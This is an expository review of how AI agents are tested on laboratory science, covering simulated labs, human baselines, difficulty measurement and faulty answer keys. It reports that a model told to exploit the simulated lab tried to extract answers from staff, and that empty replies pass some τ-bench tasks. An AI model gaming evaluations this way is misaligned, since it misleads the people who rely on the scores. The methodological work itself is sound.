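The calculators extend the record only to nearby settings, and the builders had to justify each extension in writing, for example with a relationship documented in the literature. Agents can choose from lists of settings that include 371 recorded values and 100 extrapolated ones. If neither the record nor the literature constrains a quantity, the TwinLab agent declares a "simulation limit". The request then costs nothing, and the reply states that it is not an experimental result. This rule is sensible because a language model would probably make up a number without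 it.

The tested agent sees much less than the other two agents in a run:

| Material | Tested agent | TwinLab agent | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records from before the cutoff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full record and raw files | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden truth | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for full credit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum score of each criterion | No | No | Yes |
| How the TwinLab agent produced each reading | No | Yes | Yes |
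| Tested agent's commands and searches | Yes | No | Yes |

In TwinLab, the agent that plays the laboratory is given the answer because its readings have to agree with the real cause of a problem, even if the scientists discovered that cause only later. The agent must not give hints, interpret results or swap the requested procedure for a better one. Wan and Zhu screened all 7,808 replies from 831 runs for leaks and found one that revealed a hidden mechanism unprompted, in a run that scored zero.

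### One request through the system

In one task, a laboratory measures glycogen, a stored sugar, in oyster tissue. Its readings are about 30% too low because a step that should transfer 1 µL of sample delivers only about 0.7 µL. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water, ruled them out as the cause, and never tested the 1 µL transfer. It measured the samples again and blamed the calibration.

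A more careful agent could have asked to put 1 µL of a tissue extract into each of three wells, and 10 µL of a tenfold dilution of the same extract into each of three more. All six wells should then contain the same amount of glycogen. The request and its numbers are invented, but the handling follows Wan and Zhu's rules.

The TwinLab agent searches the record for readings of this extract. Suppose it finds some for the 1 µL transfer but none for the diluted sample. It uses the recorded value for the first three wells and runs a calculator for the others. If a full microlitre of extract gives a signal of 100 and larger volumes transfer correctly, the expected signals are

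$$100 \times 1 \times 0.70 = 70 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{100}{10} \times 10 \times 1.00 = 100$$

With noise, the wells might read 68, 71 and 71 for the direct transfer, and 97, 104 and 99 for the diluted sample. The tested agent receives these six numbers as a plate reader would export them, with no comment on the 30% gap, and the software deducts the reagents from its stock.

If the tested agent had simply asked whether the 1 µL transfer was at fault, the TwinLab agent would have replied that the question needs an experimental test. The judge usually gives separate credit for the right conclusion and for evidence that the tested agent obtained during the run, so a lucky guess would earn at most part of the credit.

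### How faithful the readings are

The easiest check is whether the environment reproduces what the laboratory recorded. Wan and Zhu replayed the experiments that solve 12 tasks, using the language model DeepSeek-flash in each of three settings. They made 63 requests for conditions in the record, each in two separate sessions, and counted the deviations.

| Setting | Answers that deviated from the record | Requests that got inconsistent answers |
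|---|---|---|
| Language model with the task description | 41% | 31% |
| Language model with the laboratory's raw materials | 14% | 8% |
| TwinLab agent | 2% | 4% |

Access to the raw materials removed most of the errors, and the full TwinLab set-up removed most of the rest, leaving three wrong answers out of 126 (2%), all in one task. False readings did not always lead to a bad conclusion. Even with the crudest setting, the report from the known solution passed in 17 of 24 sessions, compared with 23 for the TwinLab agent. False readings would probably do more harm to an agent that has to find its own way than to one following a known solution.

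This check covers only experiments that the laboratory had run, but the environment is meant to allow new ones. In the evaluation runs, the TwinLab agent drew 76% of readings from the laboratory's own data, looking up 53% in the record and computing 23% with calculators calibrated on it. The other 24% presumably rest more on literature values and the builders' assumptions. Wan and Zhu also examined the experiments that matter most, 189 decisive steps in the known solutions. The record contains the conditions for 78% of these steps, another 15% partly extend a recorded condition, and 7% fall outside the record.

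To test the calculators on conditions they had not seen, Wan and Zhu hid some recorded measurements from three tasks and had a separate session rebuild the calculators without them. The median error was 0.74% for conditions between recorded ones and 2.47% for conditions beyond them. These errors are small by the standards of most biology, but only 10 of the 15 hidden readings fell within twice the laboratory's measured repeatability. If repeatability here means one standard deviation, noise alone should leave well over 80% of readings inside that range, so the calculators probably add some error. Wan and Zhu also chose tasks in which a measurement changes along a continuous variable, where a fitted curve should do well. In a second round, they hid one of four proteins used to coat microscope slides, and the rebuilt calculator predicted its average effect to within 0.6%.

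Beyond the record, several extrapolations may be equally reasonable. Wan and Zhu replaced the one they had chosen with another in six tasks and ran three agents again. In a task on oyster metabolism, for example, the calculator needs the rate at temperatures below 26 °C. Biologists often describe this with $Q_{10}$, the factor by which a rate changes over ten degrees:

$$\text{rate}(T) = \text{rate}(26) \times Q_{10}^{(T-26)/10}$$

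The original calculator used a $Q_{10}$ of 3.52 and the alternative used 2.0. At 16 °C, the rate would be 28% of its value at 26 °C with a $Q_{10}$ of 3.52, and 50% with a $Q_{10}$ of 2.0. But the agents did not run the experiment that depends most on $Q_{10}$, and the readings they took changed by at most 8%.

Across the six tasks, the replacements changed between 12% and 44% of the calculators' outputs. In the 12 pairs of runs that Wan and Zhu could compare directly, two changed between pass and fail, and the median change in score was zero. This is reassuring about the published scores, but some of the stability comes from agents never reaching the uncertain part of the model. In a fruit fly task, for example, no agent requested the strains whose readings had changed. The radiocarbon task is more worrying because one agent changed its recommendation and the correct conclusion depends on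 a quantity that the builders had to extrapolate.

On four tasks, Wan and Zhu told Opus 5.5 that the laboratory was simulated and that it could exploit any weakness. It made nine attempts, mostly by asking laboratory staff for the answer or for hidden data, and none worked. When they asked it to look for flaws instead, it claimed to find 39, of which 13 were real. None of the 13 affected the scoring.

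### What the scores measure

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 45.0 out of 100, followed by Opus 5.5 at 40.2, GPT-6.1 Sol at 31.7 and GPT-6 Astra at 30.7. The weakest configuration, GPT-6 Luna with medium reasoning effort, scored 5.4. Most models ran only once per task. Three full runs of DeepSeek-flash scored between 15.9 and 21.9, so the gap between Fable and Opus is probably too small to show which is better.

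Each task has a few core criteria, and missing full credit on any of them sets the task's score to zero, so a score of 45 does not mean that Fable did 45% of the work. This rule avoids the problem with partial credit in the earlier gel example. The known solutions averaged 97.8 when Wan and Zhu replayed them, so the tasks are solvable within the environment. Since those solutions draw on what the laboratory later learned, they don't show how a scientist would score starting from the same notes.

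On tasks that need experiments, Opus 5.5 scored zero in 16 runs. Wan and Zhu trace 12 of these failures, including the oyster run, to a decision about experiments, most often accepting an explanation without a test that could rule it out. Tests in which the agent only proposes a next step might miss such failures, because an agent can write a sound plan and then misread the results. Opus lost marks on 11 decisions that it had planned correctly. In nine of them, it followed the plan but then made mistakes in interpreting its results or writing them up.

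### A simulated year of experiments

In TwinLab-Bench, a request may use up several laboratory days of the budget, but the agent gets its result almost at once. Real experiments take time, occupy equipment and often can't be undone. Ding and Feng (2026) built the *SlowLab* benchmark around these constraints. An agent has one simulated year and four greenhouse compartments. Each crop occupies a compartment for 180 days, and cleaning takes another two, so there is time for about two rounds. The agent can stop a crop early, but then loses it.

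When the agent starts a crop, it fixes six settings, including day temperature, carbon dioxide and hours of extra light. It learns the crop's profit only at harvest, although it can read sensors in the meantime. At the end of the year it recommends one set of settings. Its score is the average profit per square metre of crops grown with those settings in three years of weather that the agent has not seen, with two planting dates in each:

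$$J = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{w=1}^{3}\;\sum_{d\,\in\,\{\text{1 Jan},\,\text{2 Jul}\}} m(d,w)$$

Here $m(d,w)$ is the profit from a crop planted on date $d$ in weather year $w$. Ding and Feng preregistered the sample size, prompts and statistical tests before the run. They tested three inexpensive models on 48 simulated sites that they had not used in development. Each site has its own plant variety, building and prices.

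| Method | Average profit (euros per m²) |
|---|---|
| Numerical optimiser | 33.62 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 29.62 |
| Standard grower's settings, no experiments | 29.34 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 28.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.02 |

After a year of experiments, the models did about as well as someone who had run none and used the standard settings. The optimiser, a statistical method that uses the results so far to choose the next trial, did much better. It had a head start, because Ding and Feng gave it the standard settings and tuned it on other simulated sites, while the models had to guess where to begin. Over the year, the optimiser improved on its starting point by 4.28 euros, and the models improved on theirs by between 1.27 and 2.65 euros.

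The models also rarely changed their plantings mid-season. In at least 94% of the campaigns in which they could read the sensors, they planted nothing new until the first round of crops had finished. They could have left two compartments empty at the start and planted them mid-season, using early readings from the others. They stopped a crop early in only one campaign. This waiting may not explain the poor results. The optimiser did plant mid-season and also gained nothing from the sensor readings, so early readings may have been of little use in this greenhouse.

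SlowLab simulates time much more realistically than it simulates greenhouses. Before the study, Ding and Feng checked the simulator against measurements from real greenhouses. It passed on carbon dioxide, but its typical error was 2.6 °C for temperature and 10 percentage points for humidity, both above the limits they had set. The results also depended heavily on how much heat was assumed to pass through the side walls. Raising that value at 16 of the sites eliminated the gap between MiMo and the optimiser and shrank the other two models' gaps by more than half. The scores are therefore weak evidence about who should run a greenhouse. The habit of waiting for every result before planting again is more informative, because it depends less directly on whether the simulator models heat flow accurately.

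### Robots and people at the bench

A physical laboratory avoids all these modelling assumptions, but few builders can afford one. *ABC-Bench* tested o4-mini-high with a physical robot. A human assistant gave the model the instructions for a DNA-assembly kit, webcam photographs of the robot's deck, and a list of which wells held which materials. The model worked out the volumes and wrote the robot's script. If the script failed to compile, the assistant pasted the error message back and asked for a correction. Once it compiled, the assistant ran it without further changes.

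All three runs worked, a higher success rate than in the simulated version of the task. The builders suggest that feedback explains the difference. In simulation, the agent could test its script with the robot maker's software but did not always do so thoroughly. At the bench, the assistant kept trying to run the script until no compilation errors remained. Most errors involved the exact name of a plate or the command for the robot's gripper, and the model fixed them after seeing the error message once. The success was therefore partly due to the assistant, who made sure the script was checked.

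Other differences may have helped too. The physical robot was a different model from the simulated one, and the assembly used a test fragment that should work, because the kit's manufacturer supplies it as a positive control. The simulated task is scored on correct volumes and incubation, whereas a real reaction may tolerate a volume that is slightly off. Three runs is also a very small sample, since a method that works half the time would succeed in all three one time in eight.

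In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger physical study, but of people. They gave 153 novices eight weeks in a wet lab to complete a series of molecular-biology tasks with very little guidance. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. The researchers chose these models partly for their scores on written tests, including LAB-Bench's questions on protocols and cloning.

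Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected much higher completion rates, and they ended up with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling the results across tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures. AI probably gave a modest benefit, smaller than the written tests had led many experts to expect.

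Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong, whereas benchmarks use questions written by experts. Some skills may also be easier to learn by watching, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the research organisation behind the trial, compares the written tests to memorising a driver's manual.

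The comparison is apt for novices but less informative about agents. In a test like TwinLab-Bench, the laboratory handles the samples, so the results predict at most how an agent would do if its requests were carried out competently. Such tests don't cover handling errors, such as a novice spilling the sample. The models in the trial are also well over a year old, and Active Site wants to repeat the study as models and users improve.

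### A perfect simulator of the wrong laboratory

A simulator can reproduce one laboratory perfectly and still be a poor guide to how an agent will perform in another. Suppose a model of the oyster laboratory returned exactly what the real laboratory would have measured for every request, including the transfer that delivers 70% of a microlitre. It would pass every fidelity test that Wan and Zhu applied. But a hospital laboratory considering an agent tested in this model has different samples, pipettes and working practices. An agent that always suspects the smallest transfer first would do very well in the model but might waste a week in the hospital.

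A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent's success rate varies between laboratories with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. A builder models $N$ laboratories chosen at random, and each model misstates the success rate by a random error with standard deviation $\varepsilon$, plus a bias $b$ that all the models share. The typical error in the estimated average success rate is

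$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon^2}{N}}$$

If $\sigma$ is 20 percentage points, one perfect model of a laboratory leaves an error of 20 points. Using 25 rough models of different laboratories, each off by about 10 points at random, reduces the error to about 4.5 points. In this case, covering many laboratories reduces error far more than modelling one perfectly. But if all 25 models also share a bias of 10 points, perhaps because their notes are tidier than real ones, the error rises to about 11 points, and adding more laboratories barely reduces it.

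TwinLab-Bench covers many laboratories, but unevenly. Seven of its 20 life-science tasks draw on the records of one group at the University of Washington, most of them about shellfish, so the life-science average may not predict performance in biology generally. The other sources are not a random sample either, because building a model of a laboratory requires unusually full published records.

A test set in one laboratory can expose a weakness that matters in another, much as Mook argued for artificial experiments. For example, accepting an explanation without testing it against the alternatives is a mistake in a hospital as well as an oyster laboratory. The score transfers less well, because it depends on how often that mistake leads to failure on each laboratory's problems. Wan and Zhu's fidelity tests compare each model with the records of the laboratory it imitates, so they can't show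 whether the agents that lead in the benchmark would also lead elsewhere. To find out, a benchmark builder would have to test a strong agent and a weak one on the same problems in a physical laboratory that the benchmark doesn't imitate.

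## Difficulty: measuring it and telling a hard task from a faulty one

A test can closely resemble laboratory work and still be useless for comparing agents if they all pass or all fail. Builders therefore need to know how hard their tasks are and where the difficulty comes from. An agent might fail to diagnose the biologist's failed assembly because it never considers leftover template, but it would get the same failing score if her notes left out that she had copied the plasmid by PCR, or if the answer key named the wrong cause.

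### Pass rates, expert time and human baselines

Difficulty depends on who attempts the task. Someone who clones genes every week would suspect leftover template within a minute, while a new chemistry student might never think of it. For AI agents, builders usually report a pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. It is easy to measure, but it counts every failure as difficulty, even those that have little to do with science.

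Inspect Evals, a public catalogue of AI tests, lists a June 2026 rerun of GPT-5.2 on parts of Laurent and colleagues' LABBench2. The model solved four of the 14 cloning questions (28.6%), but it declined about 40% of them on biosecurity grounds, so it solved roughly half of those it attempted. Technical limits can also lower scores. GPT-5.2 Pro's interface did not accept the right types of sequence file, which Laurent and colleagues say artificially lowered its scores on questions that came with files. Some benchmarks, such as *ABC-Bench*, correct for refusals and others count them as failures, so pass rates from two benchmarks may not be comparable.

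Another measure of difficulty is how long a competent person needs to do the task. This time doesn't change when a new model comes out, and anyone can understand the difference between a ten-minute task and a two-day one. But it measures the amount of work better than the chance of failure. For example, counting the colonies on fifty plates takes an afternoon, but almost nobody fails at it.

Length does make a task harder in one way, because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 97% of the time gets all 20 right in only $0.97^{20}$, or 54%, of its attempts. A similar accumulation of errors may explain the results of BixBench3, a set of 20 computational biology studies from Edison Scientific, the company where most of LABBench2's authors work. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43, and the best of 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 0.48 out of 1. Agents could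 carry out many analyses in sequence but struggled to follow a specified plan reliably from the raw data, which is a different weakness from choosing the wrong experiment.

The time an agent takes is an even poorer guide to difficulty. On Gamow Labs' LabBench, the test of 20 decisions from wet-lab records, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost the same, but Reilly and colleagues report that Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Opus took 35.

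A human baseline is the score of a specified group of people on the same tasks. It is the most useful of these measures for deciding whether an agent could take over a piece of work, but also the easiest to misread, because the score can change a great deal depending on who the people are and the conditions they work under.

### Whose baseline

The robot task in *ABC-Bench* shows how much depends on these choices. *ABC-Bench* recruited biologists with a relevant PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology or cloning, and at least two years of Python. Each had up to five hours, without AI, to write a script that would make a liquid-handling robot assemble DNA, and received $200 for each task they finished. The nine experts averaged 0.20 out of 1, with a reported margin of 0.09. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 1 in all ten of their runs.

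This result does not show that these models are far better than experts at programming laboratory robots, because the recruitment criteria did not require any experience with this robot. Its programming interface is publicly documented, so a model may have seen many examples of it, while a biologist new to the robot had to learn it within the five hours. Simple syntax errors do not explain the low human score, since the builders corrected them before scoring, but an automation engineer who writes such scripts every week would presumably do much better. The flat fee also rewarded finishing early, and it came to only $40 an hour for anyone who used the full time.

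The baseline therefore shows only that the models beat biologists who can program but may not know the robot. This may be the right comparison for a biosecurity test, which concerns what people could do without a specialist. A company deciding whether to replace its automation engineer needs a different comparison. The human baseline for LAB-Bench's cloning scenarios is weak for a different reason, because many participants didn't think the work was worth their time.

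In *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026), Phylo, which makes an agent called Biomni Lab, tested two groups of scientists on the same 15 data-analysis tasks. Senior scientists from large pharmaceutical companies scored 68.5, and junior scientists with about three years' experience scored 48.5. Biomni Lab scored 65.0, Edison Scientific's agent 52.7 and an agent running GPT-5.2 51.4. The last two agents therefore did slightly better than the junior scientists but much worse than the senior ones. The exact scores are uncertain with only 15 tasks, but a 20-point gap between two groups of professionals is a good reason to distrust any single figure for "human performance".

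Tasks that are hard for people tend to be hard for models too. BioMysteryBench, introduced in Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026), has some problems that humans can solve and others that they find difficult. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives separate scores for the two groups. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 87.5% on the human-solvable problems and 34.1% on the difficult ones, while GPT-5.6 Terra scored 83.8% and 49.4%. Both models did much worse on the difficult problems, but Sonnet 5 scored higher on the first group and Terra on the second, so human difficulty is only a rough guide to which model will do better. Problems that human experts fail to solve may also be faulty more often.

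### Which tasks separate agents

Educational testers have a standard way to describe how useful a task is for comparing people, called item response theory. It places the ability of each test-taker, $\theta$, and the difficulty of each task, $b$, on the same scale. The probability that an agent passes is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time. The discrimination parameter $a$ sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. If $a$ is large, the chance rises from near 0 to near 1 over a narrow range of ability around the task's difficulty.

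The amount a task contributes to an estimate of an agent's ability is its information:

$$I = a^2P(1-P)$$

With $a = 1$, the information falls quickly as a task gets easy:

| Chance that the agent passes | Information |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.16 |
| 95% | 0.0475 |
| 99% | 0.0099 |

About five tasks that an agent passes 95% of the time provide as much information about its ability as one that it passes half the time. The standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total information. A hundred tasks with a 50% pass rate give a standard error of 0.20 on the ability scale, and a hundred with a 95% pass rate give 0.46.

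The formula is symmetrical, so a task that an agent passes 5% of the time is as uninformative as one it passes 95% of the time. A test made up of nearly impossible tasks therefore has the same problem as a saturated one, although it may become useful when better models arrive.

Discrimination can also expose faulty tasks. Suppose the answer key for the failed assembly wrongly blames too little of the gene in the reaction. Weak agents might pass by giving this as a stock explanation, while strong agents might notice the crowded control plate, correctly blame leftover template, and fail. The estimate of $a$ would then be negative, which is a good reason to recheck the key.

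The theory has limits for AI agents. It needs results from many models, and its simplest form represents each agent's ability as a single number, which would hide differences like those between Astra and Opus 5.5. The two tie on LabBench as a whole, but Astra met 52% of the criteria on core decisions against 43% for Opus, while Opus led by 53% to 47% on integrating evidence.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues at the research organisation RAND applied the theory to tests of dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that could help people do good or harm. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (2026), they found that many tasks were no longer informative, but a group of them still separated the models. The models' recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may bear on real-world risks.

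An average over all tasks can hide gains on the hard ones. Suppose 70 of 100 tasks are saturated and a new model raises the pass rate on the other 30 from 20% to 50%. The overall score rises by only nine points. Someone who looked only at the average might think progress had slowed, even though the new model was much better at the hard tasks.

### How far LABBench2 has saturated

Edison Scientific released LABBench2 in February 2026. On Laurent and colleagues' leaderboard, which covers models from around that time, GPT-5.2 with tools has the highest average score across the benchmark's parts, at 60.9%. The best score varies widely from part to part.

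| What the agent must do | Best score on the leaderboard |
|---|---|
| Find information in clinical trials | 93.3% |
| Find information in patents | 90.9% |
| Explain why experts excluded a study | 90.0% |
| Find information in the text of papers | 85.1% |
| Troubleshoot a protocol | 61.6% |
| Retrieve entries from databases | 45.3% |
| Find and read a figure | 42.6% |
| Find information in supplementary files | 36.8% |
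| Design a cloning protocol | 35.7% |

The first models therefore already came close to saturating some parts of the new test. By August, Google DeepMind had reported overall scores of 82.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 81.2% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 80.1% for Claude Sonnet 5. These models are relatively inexpensive, so the best available at the time may have scored higher.

The 21-point rise in about six months may partly reflect differences in the harnesses Google and Edison Scientific used and in how they averaged the parts. The launch scores seem sound, because the June rerun gave similar results. GPT-5.2 scored 79.9% on the questions about papers, compared with 81.5% in Laurent and colleagues' results, and 44.7% on protocols, compared with 41.6%. Better models and harnesses probably explain most of the rise, but contamination may have contributed, because Gemini 3.7 Flash has a knowledge cutoff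 in March 2026, after the questions came out.

LABBench2 still separates generations of models, since Gemini 3.6 Flash scored six points below its successor. It is less good at separating the leaders. If each of about 1,900 questions counts equally, chance alone gives a score near 81% a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.81 \times 0.19}{1900}} \approx 0.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

The error in the difference between two models' scores is about 1.3 points, or somewhat less when comparing their answers question by question. The three leading scores span only 2.0 points. The harder parts of the benchmark may still separate these models well, but the model card gives only the overall score.

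Scores can also level off well below 100%. On 5 November, the leaderboard in Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) had five models between 79.3% and 81.1%. The remaining fifth of the test may need skills that all these models lack. Some of the answer keys may also be wrong, in which case even a perfect scientist would get a similar score.

### Vague questions

In *Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks*, Koutian Wu, who contributes tasks to a benchmark for scientific agents, describes an argument with an AI agent about one of those tasks, which was to model photosynthesis in a leaf. A reviewer had asked whether agents were failing it for the right reason. The agent replaced some of the constants in the reference solution with others that a plant physiologist could defend, and some of these versions failed the automatic check badly. The agent concluded that the task amounted to guessing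 the reference solution.

Wu did not want to add the constants to the prompt, because current agents write code so well that the task would become a programming exercise. Finding the right equations and parameters in the literature was the scientific part. The agent then recognised that the reference solution belonged to a well-known family of leaf models. They decided to name the family in the prompt and leave out the constants and equations.

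Wu describes this as the difference between hiding the answer, which every exam does, and hiding the question. A competent expert should have to work to pass, but should be able to pass by reasoning correctly. In the failed assembly, the task can fairly leave out that DpnI destroys leftover template. But asking only "what should she do next?" is unfair if the key accepts only a DpnI digest and a sensible biologist might first check the template on a gel.

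Telling a hard task from a faulty one is difficult when the prompt is vague. Real requests are often vague, as K-Bench's users show, and a good scientist can often tell what a colleague probably means. A test of that skill should contain vague prompts, but the marking has to accept every reasonable interpretation, or the agent has to be able to ask what was meant.

LABBench2's troubleshooting questions take the opposite approach. Laurent and colleagues instructed their question writers to plant an error that would clearly spoil the experiment. The prompt asks for a single important error because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes. This makes the marking fairer, but the agent also learns from the prompt that the fault lies in the written protocol, which the biologist with the empty colonies doesn't know.

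### Wrong answer keys

Phylo found both vague questions and wrong answer keys in BixBench, an earlier benchmark in which agents analyse real biological datasets and give short answers. The best agent got only about half the questions right, which did not match users' reports to the company of how useful such agents were. Some of the failures Phylo examined did come from mistakes in biology, such as confusing genes that had become more active with those that had become less active.

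Other questions lacked the information needed to reach the expected answer. One did not make clear whether "benign" samples included those labelled "likely benign". In other cases the answer key was wrong, for example because the original analysis had run already normalised data through a program designed for raw counts.

Phylo sampled the questions, removed some of the faulty ones, and repaired others with the help of domain experts. It left some details unstated where it thought a competent expert could fill them in. The same agents did much better on the resulting set of 50 questions.

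| Agent | Original BixBench | Corrected set |
|---|---|---|
| Biomni Lab | 52.2% | 88.7% |
| Edison Analysis | 42.4% | 78.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 39.5% | 65.3% |
| OpenAI's agent software with GPT-5.2 | 38.5% | 61.3% |

The table allows a rough estimate of how many questions were faulty. Suppose that no agent could pass a faulty question and that the sound questions were as hard as the corrected set. Dividing the first score by the second would then give the share of sound questions. This gives 54% to 63%, so around four in ten of the original questions would have been faulty.

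This is probably an overestimate. The sample may have been easier than the full benchmark, and clarifying a question can make it easier as well as fairer. Phylo also makes the agent that came first on both sets. Checking only the answers an agent was marked down for can reveal correct answers that the key marked wrong, but not wrong answers that it marked correct, which pushes the corrected scores up. Still, Phylo published a record of each revision, so others can check them, and mistakes like the normalised data are hard to dispute.

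Faulty questions also made the agents look more alike. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 14 points on the original benchmark and 27 on the corrected set. A question that every agent fails adds nothing to this gap.

### Checks for impossible tasks and shortcuts

A fault can also make a task too easy. τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer-service requests, includes requests that an airline agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

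Zhu and colleagues drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to catch such problems. It mainly distinguishes failures of task validity from failures of outcome validity. A test has task validity if an agent can solve a task when, and only when, it has the ability being tested. It has outcome validity if the scoring gives credit for success and nothing else. The empty replies are a failure of task validity. A rubric that gives marks for mentioning DpnI in a list of twenty possible remedies would be a failure of outcome validity. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks they examined, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

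The checklist comes from fields such as coding and customer service, but several of its items apply directly to laboratory tasks. Builders should check each answer key and, where possible, supply a program that solves the task to prove that the task is solvable. They should also look for odd patterns in trial runs. If agents keep failing an easy task, it may be impossible, and if they pass only the difficult tasks, they may have found a shortcut.

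Zhu and colleagues advise builders to freeze the test environment and avoid websites that keep changing. This conflicts with realism, because biologists look things up in live databases, a skill that LABBench2 tests. But a task that relies on a live database can become faulty after release. If a curator corrects an entry, an agent that reports the new value will be marked wrong against the old answer key.

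### Difficulty taken from laboratory records

Wan and Zhu tried to make TwinLab-Bench hard in ways that depend on experimental judgement. They list five properties that control a task's difficulty. The table below gives an invented example of each from the failed assembly.

| Property of the task | Example in the failed assembly |
|---|---|
| The budget is usually one to three times what the known solution needs | Enough repeats to test a few causes but not all of them |
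| Some materials are scarce and cannot be replaced | One tube of the original reaction is left |
| A misleading result has a plausible harmless explanation | A faint extra band looks like incomplete cutting |
| A measurement that looks decisive has another possible cause | The plates with DpnI also used a new batch of cells |
| In some tasks, the budget is too small to settle the question | Too few cells remain to compare the two treatments |

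In tasks adapted from real records, all these situations come from the record, and the builders added no problems of their own. This is an advantage over planted errors, because scientists actually faced the ambiguity. It also limits the builder's control, since a record may not contain a problem of the right difficulty. Simulators are easier to adjust. Duan and colleagues found that all six models they tested did worse as the simulated biological systems became more complex, so a builder can raise the difficulty by choosing a more complex system. It is less clear whether biologists face that kind of difficulty.

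Only eight of the 21 failed runs by Opus 5.5 had spent at least 90% of the budget, and doubling the budget for those eight turned two into passes. Most of the failures therefore came from how the agent used its experiments rather than from the size of the budget.

Wan and Zhu replayed known solutions, which averaged 97.8 out of 100. For these tasks, the replay serves the same purpose as the checklist's solver program would. It rules out tasks where full credit is impossible because the environment doesn't allow a necessary experiment or the rubric requires something unavailable. It can't rule out a vague prompt, because the replay already follows the right path. It also can't show that the answer key is correct, because the solution and the key come from the same record.

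The last property in the table could let an agent pass by answering that the evidence is insufficient, the same kind of shortcut that refusals create in τ-bench. But when Wan and Zhu gave Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-flash no budget for experiments, neither passed any tasks, so being cautious without evidence to support it does not seem to be enough to pass.

### LabBench's 406 criteria

Gamow Labs' LabBench has no environment for replaying solutions, so it is harder to tell whether its most difficult criteria are sound. Its tasks have 406 yes-or-no criteria in total, and Reilly and colleagues counted how many of the five agents met each one.

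| Agents that met the criterion | Number of criteria |
|---|---|
| None | 182 |
| One | 55 |
| Two | 40 |
| Three | 45 |
| Four | 53 |
| All five | 31 |

Of the 406 criteria, 182 were met by no agent and 31 by all five, so these 213 do not help to rank the agents. The gap between the best agent, at 40.8%, and the worst, at 18.4%, comes entirely from the other 193. An agent that met every criterion met by at least one of the five would still score only 55%.

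The five agents fail the same criteria far more often than they would by chance. If each agent's successes were spread randomly over the criteria, at its own average rate, there would be about 59 criteria that all five failed and only one that all five met. So the criteria must differ greatly in difficulty. This pattern would appear if the science were hard, but also if many of the criteria were impossible for any reasonable answer to meet.

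The problem is worst for experiment design, the ability the benchmark's builders care about most. It accounts for 70 of the criteria, and the best agent met 9% of them. If these criteria are sound, all five agents are seriously weak at designing experiments, and the criteria may separate later models well. For now, they barely help to identify which of the five designs experiments best.

Reilly and colleagues recognised that hard benchmarks often contain unreasonable criteria, and they ran a small test. They chose five core decisions that no agent had got right. They added one sentence to each task that pointed to evidence GPT-6 Astra already had, without stating the answer. Astra then made all five decisions correctly, and its score on the tasks rose.

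| Task | Score without the hint | Score with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next two experiments on a drug response | 20% | 75% |
| Reviewing a model of chromosome structure | 23% | 64% |
| Judging which RNA transcripts may code for proteins | 50% | 82% |
| Comparing evidence on DNA motifs across datasets | 35% | 60% |
| Choosing how to prepare DNA for sequencing | 35% | 40% |

The records in the drug-response task covered four treatments that kill cells. One of them strongly activated NF-κB, a signalling pathway, within 15 minutes, but no experiment had tested whether the pathway caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed the right test but ranked it second. The hint was "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander."

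In the sequencing task, the agent had to choose between methods of cutting DNA into fragments. All five agents preferred the method whose most common fragment length was 238 base pairs, although it left many much longer fragments. The laboratory chose a method whose most common length was 210 base pairs and which left few long fragments. After a hint to judge the whole range of fragment sizes, Astra agreed with the laboratory.

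This is reasonable evidence that these five decisions were possible, and luck is an unlikely explanation. Even if Astra had a 50% chance of getting each decision right on a second attempt without help, it would get all five right only 3% of the time. But the test used one model and one run per task, and it left at least 177 of the 182 unmet criteria unexamined. The company also wants to sell tasks like these, so it has an interest in showing that they are fair.

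The hints are also stronger than they look. Asking for the experiment that separates a cause from a bystander nearly states the rule for ranking the experiments, and the agent had already designed the experiment that fits that rule. Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but do not reliably recall it. Astra may instead have taken the hint as a sign of what the grader wanted. Adding hints that point to real but less important evidence would test this. If Astra switched to a wrong decision just as readily, the original result would reflect obedience to hints more than latent knowledge.

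### Whether the laboratory's decision is the right key

A hint can lead an agent to give the answer in the key even if the key is wrong. In LabBench, the criteria come from what the laboratory decided. The laboratory may have run one experiment first because the reagents were in the freezer or because a student was leaving in June. An agent given only the scientific records has no access to such reasons. Singhal notes the same problem at Benchling.

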